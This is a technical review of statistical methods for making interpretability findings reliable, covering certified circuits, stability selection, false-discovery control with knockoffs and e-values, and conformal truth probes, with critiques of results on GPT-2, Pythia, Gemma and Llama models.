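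Reruns on the same examples agree closely. When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds, the certified circuits overlapped by 97% on average. But a certificate for one edit to a list of 50 examples doesn't cover another researcher starting with different photographs. It also doesn't cover changes as large as those in the resampling test of Méloux and colleagues, which leaves out about 37% of the examples each time and found that circuits varied widely.

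A larger radius requires deleting more of the examples in each run, so the tool needs more examples to start with. With 50 photographs per class, radii of 11 and 59 left about three photographs or fewer in each run. The circuits became much less accurate, and in one analysis the tool abstained on 50% to 75% of components. With 1,000 photographs, certified circuits outperformed ordinary ones on every dataset, even at a radius of 59.

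The large radii reported for GPT-2 small are more doubtful. For two of the three language tasks, Anani and colleagues report radii of 42 to 59 edits from only 100 prompts. They use a deletion probability of 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). A component can appear in more than 90% of runs only if the search also selects it when no prompts remain. If the software instead redraws until at least one prompt remains, the formula for r no longer applies, and for τ = 0.90 the same reasoning protects the majority against 29 replacements instead of 50.

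### Are certified circuits more accurate?

To test a circuit, Anani and colleagues switch off everything outside it and measure how often the network still gives the right answer. For images, they found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on the same photographs and on four shifted datasets. For GPT-2, the tasks were identifying who receives something, a harder version of that task with longer prompts, and naming the year after a given year. The table shows each method's results at the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy. Size is the share of candidate components kept.

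| Test | Whole model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size, ordinary → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% → 34% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% → 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred photographs) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% → 42% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% → 42% |
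| GPT-2, recipient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% → 12.9% |
| GPT-2, harder recipient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% → 12.5% |
| GPT-2, next year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% → 1% |
| GPT-2, recipient with distractions | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80% → 49% |
| GPT-2, harder recipient with distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% → 30% |
| GPT-2, next year with distractions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% → 0.8% |

Surprisingly, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 7% for the whole model to 94% for only part of it. The way accuracy was measured may explain this. Anani and colleagues test the crocodile circuit only on photographs labeled "crocodile", so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. Removing neurons that support other classes pushes a circuit toward always giving the same answer. Anani and colleagues observe that accuracy on images falls when a larger circuit restores competing features.

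The ImageNet-O result strengthens this suspicion. None of the objects in that dataset belongs to any of the network's classes, so every photograph's label is wrong and a higher score means more mistakes. The certified circuits predicted the labelled class 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the whole model. One could settle the question by running each circuit on photographs of other classes and counting how often it wrongly predicts its own class.

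The GPT-2 results don't have this weakness, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt and a constant answer would fail. On the ordinary prompts, certified circuits kept 100% accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On the harder prompts with distractions, they were more accurate at almost the same size. These results are better evidence that abstaining removes parts a circuit doesn't need. They are still somewhat optimistic, because Anani and colleagues reported the best of the nine combinations of τ and p_del they tried for each task.

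In the image experiments, a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than a single circuit but worse than the certified one, so the strict threshold helps beyond averaging. But on a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by only about two percentage points at their best sizes.

Anani and colleagues also examined the neurons on which the tool abstained. In the circuit for digital watches, these mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that appear with watches, while the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials. They regard the hands, wrists and other accompanying things as spurious cues. But the network may use a wrist as evidence when one is visible, and the vote may be split because only some photographs show one. An auditor looking for such shortcuts needs to see the undecided components as well as the certified circuit.

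### Changing something else

A certificate covers only the kind of change that the tool tests, and several other methods test different changes. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reveals more of the input to the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) varies both the input to a fixed circuit and the values that stand in for the rest of the network. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the analyst's settings.

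| Method | What changes | What the auditor may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues, pixels | The image, by a small distance | "No such change turns a majority for 'important' into one for 'unimportant'." |
| Anani and colleagues, circuits | The list of examples | "No r edits turn a majority for 'in' into one for 'out'." |
| Jin and colleagues | How many features the model sees | "At least 90% of such additions leave the prediction unchanged." |
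| Hadad and colleagues | The input, or the replacement values, within a continuous range | "The circuit's output stays close to the model's throughout this range." |
| Parekh | The thresholds for pruning a graph | "This connection survives every setting we tried." |

Jin and colleagues keep the quarter of the features that an attribution method ranks highest and hide the rest. They then reveal up to r of the hidden features at random and measure how often the model's prediction stays the same. They call this frequency the *stability rate* and the approach soft stability. In one example, a vision transformer recognises a loggerhead turtle from the image patches that LIME selected, but revealing three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef".

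Estimating the stability rate to within ε, with a failure chance of δ, takes

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions, however large the image is. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, N is 738. An auditor who only wants to show that the rate is high can use fewer. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then at most 5% of all additions change it, again with 95% confidence.

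This second test does not prove what Jin and colleagues call *hard stability*, which means that no addition changes the prediction, although they present it as a certificate of it. If an image has 196 patches and the explanation includes 49 of them, there are 10,731 pairs that could be added, and 59 samples would almost certainly miss a single harmful pair. An earlier method does prove hard stability, but only for a smoothed model, which averages its predictions over randomly masked inputs. At the level of smoothing common in earlier experiments, the method guarantees stability for at most two added features. The smoothed model is also less accurate than the original, which is the one the sampling test checks.

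In experiments with image classifiers, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods. For the language model RoBERTa, the methods' rates were hard to distinguish. The rate measures whether the selected features are enough to determine the prediction, not whether the attribution method would select them again.

### Proving that a circuit matches its model

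Hadad and colleagues use a *neural network verifier*, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. They join the model to a copy in which only the circuit is active and feed the same input to both. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each one if the proof still succeeds without it.

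The usual approach checks the tolerance only on sampled inputs. On four small image tasks, only 10% to 47% of the circuits found this way stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to the inputs. All of the verified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 for a classifier of small photographs from CIFAR-10. But finding a verified circuit for this classifier took about 50 minutes, while sampling took less than a second.

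A second test varies the values of the components outside the circuit. Researchers usually set these to zero or to their averages. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to match the model for every value these components could take on inputs in a given region. Between 33% and 63% of the ordinary circuits passed.

This is a stronger guarantee than stability under edits to the examples, because it compares the circuit with the model. A circuit that always gave the same answer would fail unless the model also did so throughout the region. However, the method can't mark individual components as "undetermined". If the verifier can't complete a proof, the component stays in the circuit, and the reader can't tell it from one the circuit needs. Current verifiers also can't handle the largest models.

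Even a proof that covers every input doesn't show that a circuit is unique. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that, like the XOR network in the second section, contains separate circuits that each match it on every input. An auditor who found one of them could prove that it is sufficient, but not that the network relies on it alone.

### Voting over the analyst's settings

Parekh's CIRCUS addresses the disagreement between analysts that Mahale measured. It builds one attribution graph for a prompt and prunes it separately with several pairs of thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. Edges that survive every pair form the core. Those that survive at least half, but not all, are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. An analyst can report the core and abstain on all other edges.

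The vote adds nothing if each pair of thresholds is stricter than the last, because the core is then the result of the strictest pair. Parekh avoids this by using some pairs that are strict for nodes and lenient for edges, and others that are lenient for nodes and strict for edges.

With nine settings, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived at least one setting. On Gemma-2-2B, it retained 81% of the graph's total influence on average, but it retained more influence than an equal number of random edges on only 37 of 50 prompts. A causal test on 20 prompts gave clearer support. Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with those from a prompt that has a different answer, which moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as replacing all the nodes did. Replacing random nodes moved it 20% as far.

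Parekh claims no formal guarantee, because the analyst chose a fixed list of settings. The vote also covers only pruning thresholds. A different attribution method or different replacement values could change the graph before pruning begins.

### From stable to true

Parekh adapted the vote from a statistical method that does promise something about truth. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw many random halves of a dataset, run a selection algorithm on each, and keep the variables that it selects in at least a share π of the runs. If the algorithm selects q of p variables on average, then the expected number of false selections is at most

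q² / ((2π − 1) · p).

They illustrate the method with data on 4,088 bacterial genes and vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the 115 samples, so the shuffled genes could have no real connection with the vitamin. A standard selection method with its usual settings chose 14 shuffled genes. With voting, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones, and with extra randomisation all six ranked ahead of every shuffled gene.

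The bound is useful only if each run selects few components. If each run selected 1% of GPT-2's 32,491 edges, a threshold of 95% would allow about 3.6 false edges on average. If each run selected a third of the 3,840 neurons in ResNet-101, the same threshold would allow more than 470 false neurons on average. The bound limits the expected number of false selections, not the false discovery rate.

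The bound also assumes that the algorithm does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, so the algorithm doesn't favour some of them over others. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduces a version of the method that runs the algorithm on both halves of each random split. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), later bounds by Shah and Samworth need neither assumption.

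A stability certificate requires neither assumption, but it doesn't establish that a finding is true. An algorithm that ignored the examples and always returned the same 100 neurons would get a certificate of any size. The grid-like gradient patterns come close to this. When guided backpropagation scores pixels directly, it also mainly highlights edges in the image, regardless of where the relevant object is.

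Anani and colleagues answer this objection with experiments in which more stable findings were also better. When they raised τ from 0.60 to 0.75, a larger share of the pixels certified as important fell in the correct quarter of the grid for nearly all methods. For circuits, they note that the certified ones were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. They also searched for each circuit again on shifted data, and the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the circuits found the second time than ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O.

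The pixel result is good evidence because the grid test has a known right answer, although that answer is the object's location, not what the classifier used. The accuracy of the image circuits is weak evidence for the reasons above, and the smaller GPT-2 circuits are better evidence. These results suggest that abstaining removes many accidental errors from methods that already work reasonably well. They don't suggest that it removes systematic errors, since the gradient patterns received the most certificates but located objects no better than chance.

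The random-weights check from the second section can expose some systematic errors. If the tool certifies almost as many components in the random network as in the trained one, its certificates are weak evidence of what the trained network has learned. A model with a planted mechanism allows a stricter test, because the auditor can count how many certified components belong to that mechanism.

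## How can a tool limit the share of false features it reports?

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 sparse autoencoder features for a link to some behaviour and accepts every link that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. About 500 features will pass even if none has a real link. Stability selection, described in the previous section, bounds the number of false findings, but readers usually care more about their share, because five false features do much less harm in a list of 200 than in a list of six.

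*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports results from a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some components of its activations on 300 film-review sentences passed a test for a link to sentiment at the 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these findings. But a probe on the same network predicted sentiment better than chance, and this correction would not remove that result, because even a random network's activations carry some information about the words in the input.

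### Correcting for many tests

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature has no link. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. If the permitted error is 0.05, each of 10,000 features would need a p-value below 0.000005. The correction limits the chance of even one false finding, but it misses many real ones.

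The false discovery rate is less strict. It is the average share of false findings over repeated analyses, where an analysis that reports no findings counts as a share of zero.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls this rate. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank k, that is no larger than k × q/m, where q is the target rate. It then reports the first k features. With ten features and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on:

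| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 | 0.081 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.10 | No |

The procedure reports the first four features, including the third, because the fourth is within its limit of 0.04. An uncorrected 10% test would report six, and Bonferroni's correction would report only two. The limits make sense because if all ten features were irrelevant, about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 of them would have p-values below 0.04, which is 10% of the four reported.

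*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses this correction when testing, in each layer, whether removing features that respond to a single word or word fragment has a larger effect than removing random features. One layer of Gemma-2-2B had a p-value of 0.047, which is significant at the 5% level in a single test but was not significant after the correction.

The procedure needs valid p-values that are either independent or dependent only in certain ways. Autoencoder features often overlap, and testing each one separately can mislead. For example, a feature for exclamation marks may pass a sentiment test because enthusiastic reviews contain many of them, even if it adds no information about sentiment beyond what the features for praise provide.

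### Comparing each feature with a decoy

*Model-X knockoffs*, which Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, introduced, avoid p-values altogether. A feature counts as relevant only if it provides information about the label that all the other features together do not. The method has four steps:

1. Build a decoy for each feature without looking at the labels. The decoys must copy the way the features vary together, so that swapping any features with their decoys would leave the joint distribution unchanged.
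2. Train one model to predict the label from the features and decoys together, and record the importance of each, such as the size of its coefficient.
3. Subtract each decoy's importance from that of its feature. Call the difference W.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and report the features with W ≥ t.

An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its decoy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features that lose to their decoys by at least t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features win by at least t. Suppose the target share of false features is 10%. If 50 features win by at least 0.15 and six lose by at least that much, the ratio is (6 + 1)/50, or 14%, which is too high. If 40 win by at least 0.20 and three lose by at least that much, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%,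 and the tool reports those 40 features.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, if the tool reports any features, it must report at least 10 at a 10% target and at least 20 at a 5% target.

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) warns that using a shuffled copy of the feature as the decoy, though simpler, can lead to extremely poor control of the share of false features. A shuffled copy of the exclamation-mark feature would have no relation to praise, so the real feature could score higher than its decoy without being relevant.

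### The search for sentiment features

Enkhbayar used knockoffs in the sentiment study from the first section and selected 129 of 512 features at a target rate of 10%. The 512 were the most active features in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and the data were 4,096 sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar built the decoys from a bell-curve (Gaussian) model and measured importance with a logistic regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. The threshold was 0.158, and the rule implies that at most 11 features scored below their decoys by at least that much.

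The study did not test the method on a case with known answers. It reports that the classifier was right on 77.4% of the sentences, but the classifier was trained on those same sentences. It also reports that the selected features had an average W 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. Selection alone would create some of this gap, since taking the top quarter of pure bell-curve noise would give a ratio of about 2. All results come from one random seed, and a new seed would produce new decoys and perhaps a different list of features.

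Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading patterns. A simpler explanation is that these features are irrelevant, since under this method an irrelevant feature should lose to its decoy about half the time.

### Do the decoys fit?

The guarantee requires the true joint distribution of the features. Autoencoder features are never negative and are usually zero. For example, the feature with the third-highest W in the study was active on only 5% of sentences. A Gaussian decoy for it could be negative and would hardly ever be exactly zero, so the two would be easy to tell apart, but the proof requires them to be interchangeable.

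In *Knockoffs for the Mass*, Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) show that decoys from a poorly fitting model can push the false discovery rate far above its target. They simulated 30 features from a mixture of three bell curves. Ten determined the label, ten were irrelevant but correlated with the first ten, and ten were unrelated. With a target of 20%, decoys from a fitted mixture of three bell curves gave a false discovery rate of 18%, but decoys from a single bell curve gave 56%. The single curve missed most of the correlations, so the irrelevant but correlated features easily outscored their decoys.

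*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proves that the false discovery rate exceeds its target by an amount proportional to the error in estimating each feature's distribution given the other features. The size of this error is unknown for the 512 sentiment features, so the 10% target is not guaranteed.

A researcher could check the decoys by keeping the real activations and inventing labels that depend on a chosen set of features, such as 50 of them. Every other feature the method reports would then be a false discovery. Repeating this with different chosen features would give an estimate of the actual share of false discoveries.

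### Linked to the label but not used by the model

Even perfect decoys would show only that a feature carries information about the label. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for features that differ between GPT-2 small's right and wrong answers on 300 prompts about who receives an object. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed Holm's correction, which, like Bonferroni's, limits the chance of any false finding. The strongest, a feature for cryptographic keys, fired when the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts but on only 19 of the other 255.

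The link is real, but removing the feature did not improve the model's answers. The model answered three of the 45 prompts correctly before the removal and two after it. The feature ranked first for only one of the five random seeds the researchers used to generate the prompts.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how common such cases are. In two Pythia models, the researchers took features that fire unusually often before a particular word and removed them one at a time. Removal harmed the prediction of that word more than other predictions for 45% of the features they could test, compared with only 0.5% of equally active control features. A feature's link to a word is therefore a useful clue that the model uses the feature to predict that word, but the test found no support for this in the other 55%. Whether the model uses those features is unknown, because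 the test could have missed a small effect.

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the model uses only the second. Changing the first alone would do nothing, but no statistic computed from their natural values can distinguish the two. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

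In another example, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language of Turkey. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 35% to 40%. Across four models, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of such effects in 17% to 35% of cases, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. Gradients were correct in 91% to 97%. To claim that a model uses certain features, a researcher should therefore apply the correction for multiple tests to the results of interventions.

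### Betting on a concept

Interventions take computing time, so it would help to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.06, collects more data and tests again has had two chances of a false finding. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recommends *e-values* for such cases. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets that there is a link, in a game that would be fair if there were none.

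Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, use this idea to test whether an image classifier's output depends on a concept. To test "stripes" for the class "zebra", a program takes two images and records the zebra score and the amount of stripes in each. It then swaps the two amounts to create false pairs, and bets that a rule learned from earlier images can tell the true pairs from the false ones. If the zebra score has nothing to do with stripes, the true and false pairs look alike and the average payoff is zero. The wealth starts at 1 and changes each round:

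new wealth = old wealth × (1 + share bet × payoff).

In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tool can therefore report a link when its wealth reaches 20 times the stake, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however often someone checks. If it bets half its wealth each round, reaching that level takes 17 rounds when the payoff is always 0.4 and 62 when it is always 0.1. Teneggi and Sulam use this speed to rank concepts by importance.

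This version tests each concept separately, so "stick" may pass the test for the class "dog" only because sticks often appear with tails and paws. A second version tests whether a concept adds information beyond the other concepts, and a third tests a concept's importance for a single image. Both require a model of how the concepts or activations vary together, so they share a weakness with knockoffs.

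Tests that can be stopped at any time still need a correction when a tool tests many concepts. For 20 concepts and a false discovery rate of 5%, the first concept must reach a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400, the second 200, the third 133, and so on. This rule controls the false discovery rate no matter how the concepts depend on one another.

A concept that has not reached its threshold is undecided. In one experiment, Teneggi and Sulam stopped each test after 1,000 samples. A tool that stops this way could report "not yet decided: wealth 3 after 1,000 samples, 20 needed", and another auditor could continue the test from a wealth of 3 with new images. Even a wealth close to zero does not show that the concept is irrelevant, because the program may have bet on the wrong pattern.

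In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applies betting to feature removal. The method made no false discoveries in ten runs on a synthetic task with known answers. On GPT-2 small, with a target false discovery rate of 5%, it selected six of 89 features for the task of naming a recipient, while Gaussian knockoffs selected none. If Khera used the threshold rule above with the same target, knockoffs could not have selected only six features, because the rule selects either none or at least 20.

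### Unselected does not mean absent

A tool with a low false discovery rate can still miss many relevant features. Suppose 100 of 10,000 features are relevant and the tool has a 30% chance of detecting each one. It might report 33 features, three of them false, and meet its 10% target. Any one of the 9,967 unreported features is very probably irrelevant, but together they include 70 of the 100 relevant ones.

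Enkhbayar's figures cast doubt on the conclusion that three quarters of the tested features carry no signal. Of the 512 features, 332 beat their decoys and 180 did not. Irrelevant features should win no more often than they lose, so they account for at most about 180 of the wins, which leaves about 150 relevant features. If 10% of the 129 selected features are false, the selection includes only 116 relevant features and leaves out more than 30. This estimate is rough, and badly fitting decoys could inflate it.

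A relevant feature may go unselected for several other reasons:

- The researcher may never have tested it. Enkhbayar kept only the most active 2% of the features and notes that this step may miss rare but important ones.
- Another feature may carry the same information. If an autoencoder splits one concept between two features that nearly always fire together, each adds almost nothing to the other, and the method may report neither. Testing the two as a group would avoid this.
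- Its decoy may be too similar to it. A decoy identical to its feature satisfies every requirement, as Gimenez and colleagues point out, but W is then always zero. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on knockoffs in genetics, reports a simulation in which the features were so redundant that Gaussian decoys could detect nothing.

To answer "no", an auditor has to choose the smallest effect that would matter and show that the feature's effect is smaller. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for intervention effects, and these intervals remain valid however often the researcher checks them. Suppose an effect matters only if it changes the probability of an answer by at least two percentage points. If the interval for removing a feature runs from −0.5 to +1 points, the auditor can report that the feature has no effect that matters on prompts of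 this kind. If it runs from −0.5 to +4, the answer is "undetermined". An auditor who reports many such negatives needs to correct for the number of tests here too.

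## Do probes abstain on inputs unlike those they were calibrated on?

A probe turns an activation into a single score, such as how far the activation lies on the "true" side of a flat boundary. The sign of that score always gives an answer. Conformal prediction lets the probe abstain by testing each label separately and answering only when exactly one passes. The probe then abstains on inputs near the boundary, but often still answers on unfamiliar ones.

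### Empty sets and sets with two labels

Suppose a probe's score s is positive for "true" and negative for "false", and an auditor has 99 calibration statements with known labels. The margin of a statement is s if it is true and −s if it is false, so a negative margin is an error. For 90% coverage, the auditor finds the tenth smallest margin, t, and applies two tests to each new statement:

- include the label "true" if s ≥ t
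- include the label "false" if −s ≥ t.

The threshold t is positive if the probe made fewer than ten errors on the calibration statements, and negative otherwise. With t = 0.5, a statement with a score of 0.2 fails both tests and gets an empty set. With t = −0.5, it passes both tests and gets both labels.

The probe abstains when the set is empty or contains both labels. An empty set means that neither label fits the statement as well as the correct label fitted most calibration statements. A set with both labels means that the probe is too inaccurate to rule out either one.

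Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, interpret an empty prediction set as a sign that an input is too unusual for any class. This is only partly right for a probe with two classes. Their measure of fit ranks statements by margin, so the undetermined region always surrounds the decision boundary. Like other confidence scores, the measure does not identify unfamiliar inputs far from the boundary.

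Even a probe that makes no errors would return an empty set, and so abstain, on about 10% of ordinary statements, because the rule is calibrated for 90% coverage. Abstention is therefore evidence that a probe detects strange inputs only if the probe abstains clearly more often on them than on ordinary ones.

### Cities that do not exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with 22,655 statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Of these, 6,252 used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," so a model would have no information about whether they were true or false. A program assembled the names from letter sequences in real ones, and the researchers removed any they found in reference lists or, for cities and drugs, in web searches. They probed 16 open language models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral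 and Qwen families.

The simplest probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at the last token (word or punctuation mark). It was calibrated only on true and false statements, with a permitted error of 10%. A probe that detected a real signal of truth should have abstained on the invented names.

Across the Gemma and Qwen models, the probe abstained on only 2% to 34% of the statements with invented names and confidently labelled the rest true or false. The table compares four cases.

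| Target model and subject | Undetermined: true statements | Undetermined: false statements | Undetermined: invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (chat version), cities | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma-7B (chat version), drugs | 36% | 27% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, words | 16% | 16% | 25% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, cities | 10% | 7% | 42% |

The probe abstained much more often on invented names than on real ones only in the last case, and even there it labelled more than half of the invented names. In the second case, it abstained often, but no more often on invented drugs than on real ones.

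For Gemma-2-9B, a second probe, designed to cope with negation, labelled practically all the statements about invented cities "false", even though half of them were negated, such as "Staakess is not located in Marbate". If it is reasonable to label "Staakess is located in Marbate" false because Staakess doesn't exist, then the negated statement should be true.

None of this violates the coverage guarantee, because it applies only to new statements that are exchangeable with the calibration statements. Statements with invented names are not exchangeable with those, and neither of the probe's two labels is correct for them.

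The probe also failed after a smaller change, when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied it to every token of a sentence and kept the most confident label. For Llama-3-8B, it then labelled every statement about cities "true", and its Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect classification, 0 for chance) fell from 0.66 to 0. Activations from the middle of a sentence differ from those at the end, and the probe labelled them confidently even where the sentence had not yet made a claim.

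### Adding a class for "neither"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe with three classes: true, false and neither. They call it sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning, and train it in three stages for each class:

1. Treat each statement as a collection of token activations, and fit a linear classifier on the assumption that at least one token in a statement of that class carries the signal.
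2. Find the highest-scoring tokens in the part of the statement that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and label only these as positive.
3. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.

A further step combines the three classifiers' outputs into probabilities, and a conformal rule determines which labels to report. The probe put 94% to 100% of the statements with invented names in the "neither" class, depending on the model and subject. It could still abstain, and for the chat version of Gemma-7B it abstained on 35% of the true and false statements about drugs.

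Most of this improvement seems to come from the third class, not from the special training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained an ordinary three-class classifier on the last token alone. The table shows the average correlation coefficient when they trained each probe on one subject and tested it on the other two. The figures for the three-class probes do not include conformal abstention.

| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on drugs | Trained on words |
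|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, last token | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Three classes, last token | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Three classes, sAwMIL | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The special training matters when nobody knows which token to read. The ordinary three-class classifier fell to between 0.24 and 0.40 when applied to whole sentences, while sAwMIL's results in the table already come from whole sentences.

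sAwMIL's training data included statements with invented names, so these results don't show that it recognises unfamiliar inputs in general. The names for all three subjects also came from the same kind of program, so the probe may detect made-up words instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing it on more natural cases, such as facts that became known only after a model's training.

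The experiment shows that the activations contain enough information to separate invented names from real ones. The two-class probe misses this information because it measures activations along only one direction, so an activation that is unusual in every other direction can still get an ordinary score.

### A new task can change what the score means

A probe may fail on a new kind of task even when every input has a correct label. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main target model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and two other models gave similar results.

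Probes transferred well between similar datasets, such as two sets of general knowledge questions, but mostly did badly elsewhere. To see why, Azizian and colleagues compared the directions the probes had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs of directions had a similarity below 0.5, while the directions for the two general knowledge sets were above 0.7. Similarity accounted for about a third of the variation in how much a probe's performance dropped on another task.

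The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activations would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.3 would indicate a good deal in common. Still, when Azizian and colleagues looked for the best weighted combination of six probes for the seventh task, it did worse than a probe trained on that task. A non-linear probe trained on the other six tasks did no better than a linear one.

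However, a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, so one probe can work on several tasks if its training data include them.

Azizian and colleagues then tested whether a cautious threshold could make a probe safe on a task it had never seen. They trained and calibrated on six tasks and tested on the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers as correct. An ordinary conformal threshold uses only the wrong answers in the calibration set. With 99 wrong answers, the probe would accept a new answer only if its score exceeded the 70th smallest of their scores. They also tried a conformal method designed for new tasks, which uses the differences between calibration tasks.

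| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted (mean) | Wrong answers accepted (80th percentile) | Correct answers accepted (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Ordinary conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task threshold stayed below 30% even at the 80th percentile, but it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

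The stricter multi-task threshold only slightly improved accuracy among the accepted answers. Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. At the average acceptance rates, the ordinary threshold accepts 56 correct and 25 wrong answers, so 69% of the accepted answers are correct. The multi-task threshold accepts 24 correct and 9 wrong answers, so 73% are correct. Raising the threshold improves accuracy only if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and on an unfamiliar task they may barely do so.

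### Predicting behaviour before the model writes

Conformal probes work better when their calibration data resemble the data they are used on. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of a prompt to predict the answer the model would give after written reasoning. When a probe was confident, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. Across 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

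The probes could also predict refusals. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, a probe made a prediction in 83% of cases, and more than 90% of these predictions were right. On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, the probes were about as accurate at predicting whether the model would decline to answer, but they made predictions in only 44% and 15% of cases. The probes were worse at predicting when the model would fail to follow a required data format. On one dataset, the probe abstained every time, and on another its accuracy fell to 84%.

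The threshold Ashok and May use doesn't provide the conformal guarantee they describe. To limit selective risk, they choose the lowest confidence above which at least 90% of the validation predictions are right. Unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, this leaves no margin for validation accuracy that is high by chance, so an accuracy of 84% against a target of 90% is unsurprising.

Ashok and May also tested probes on datasets absent from both training and calibration. These probes saved 81% of the computation and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The two averages cover different datasets, so they aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that the probes abstained more often on unfamiliar data. The drop in accuracy understates how often the probes mispredicted the model's answer, because that answer was often wrong anyway.

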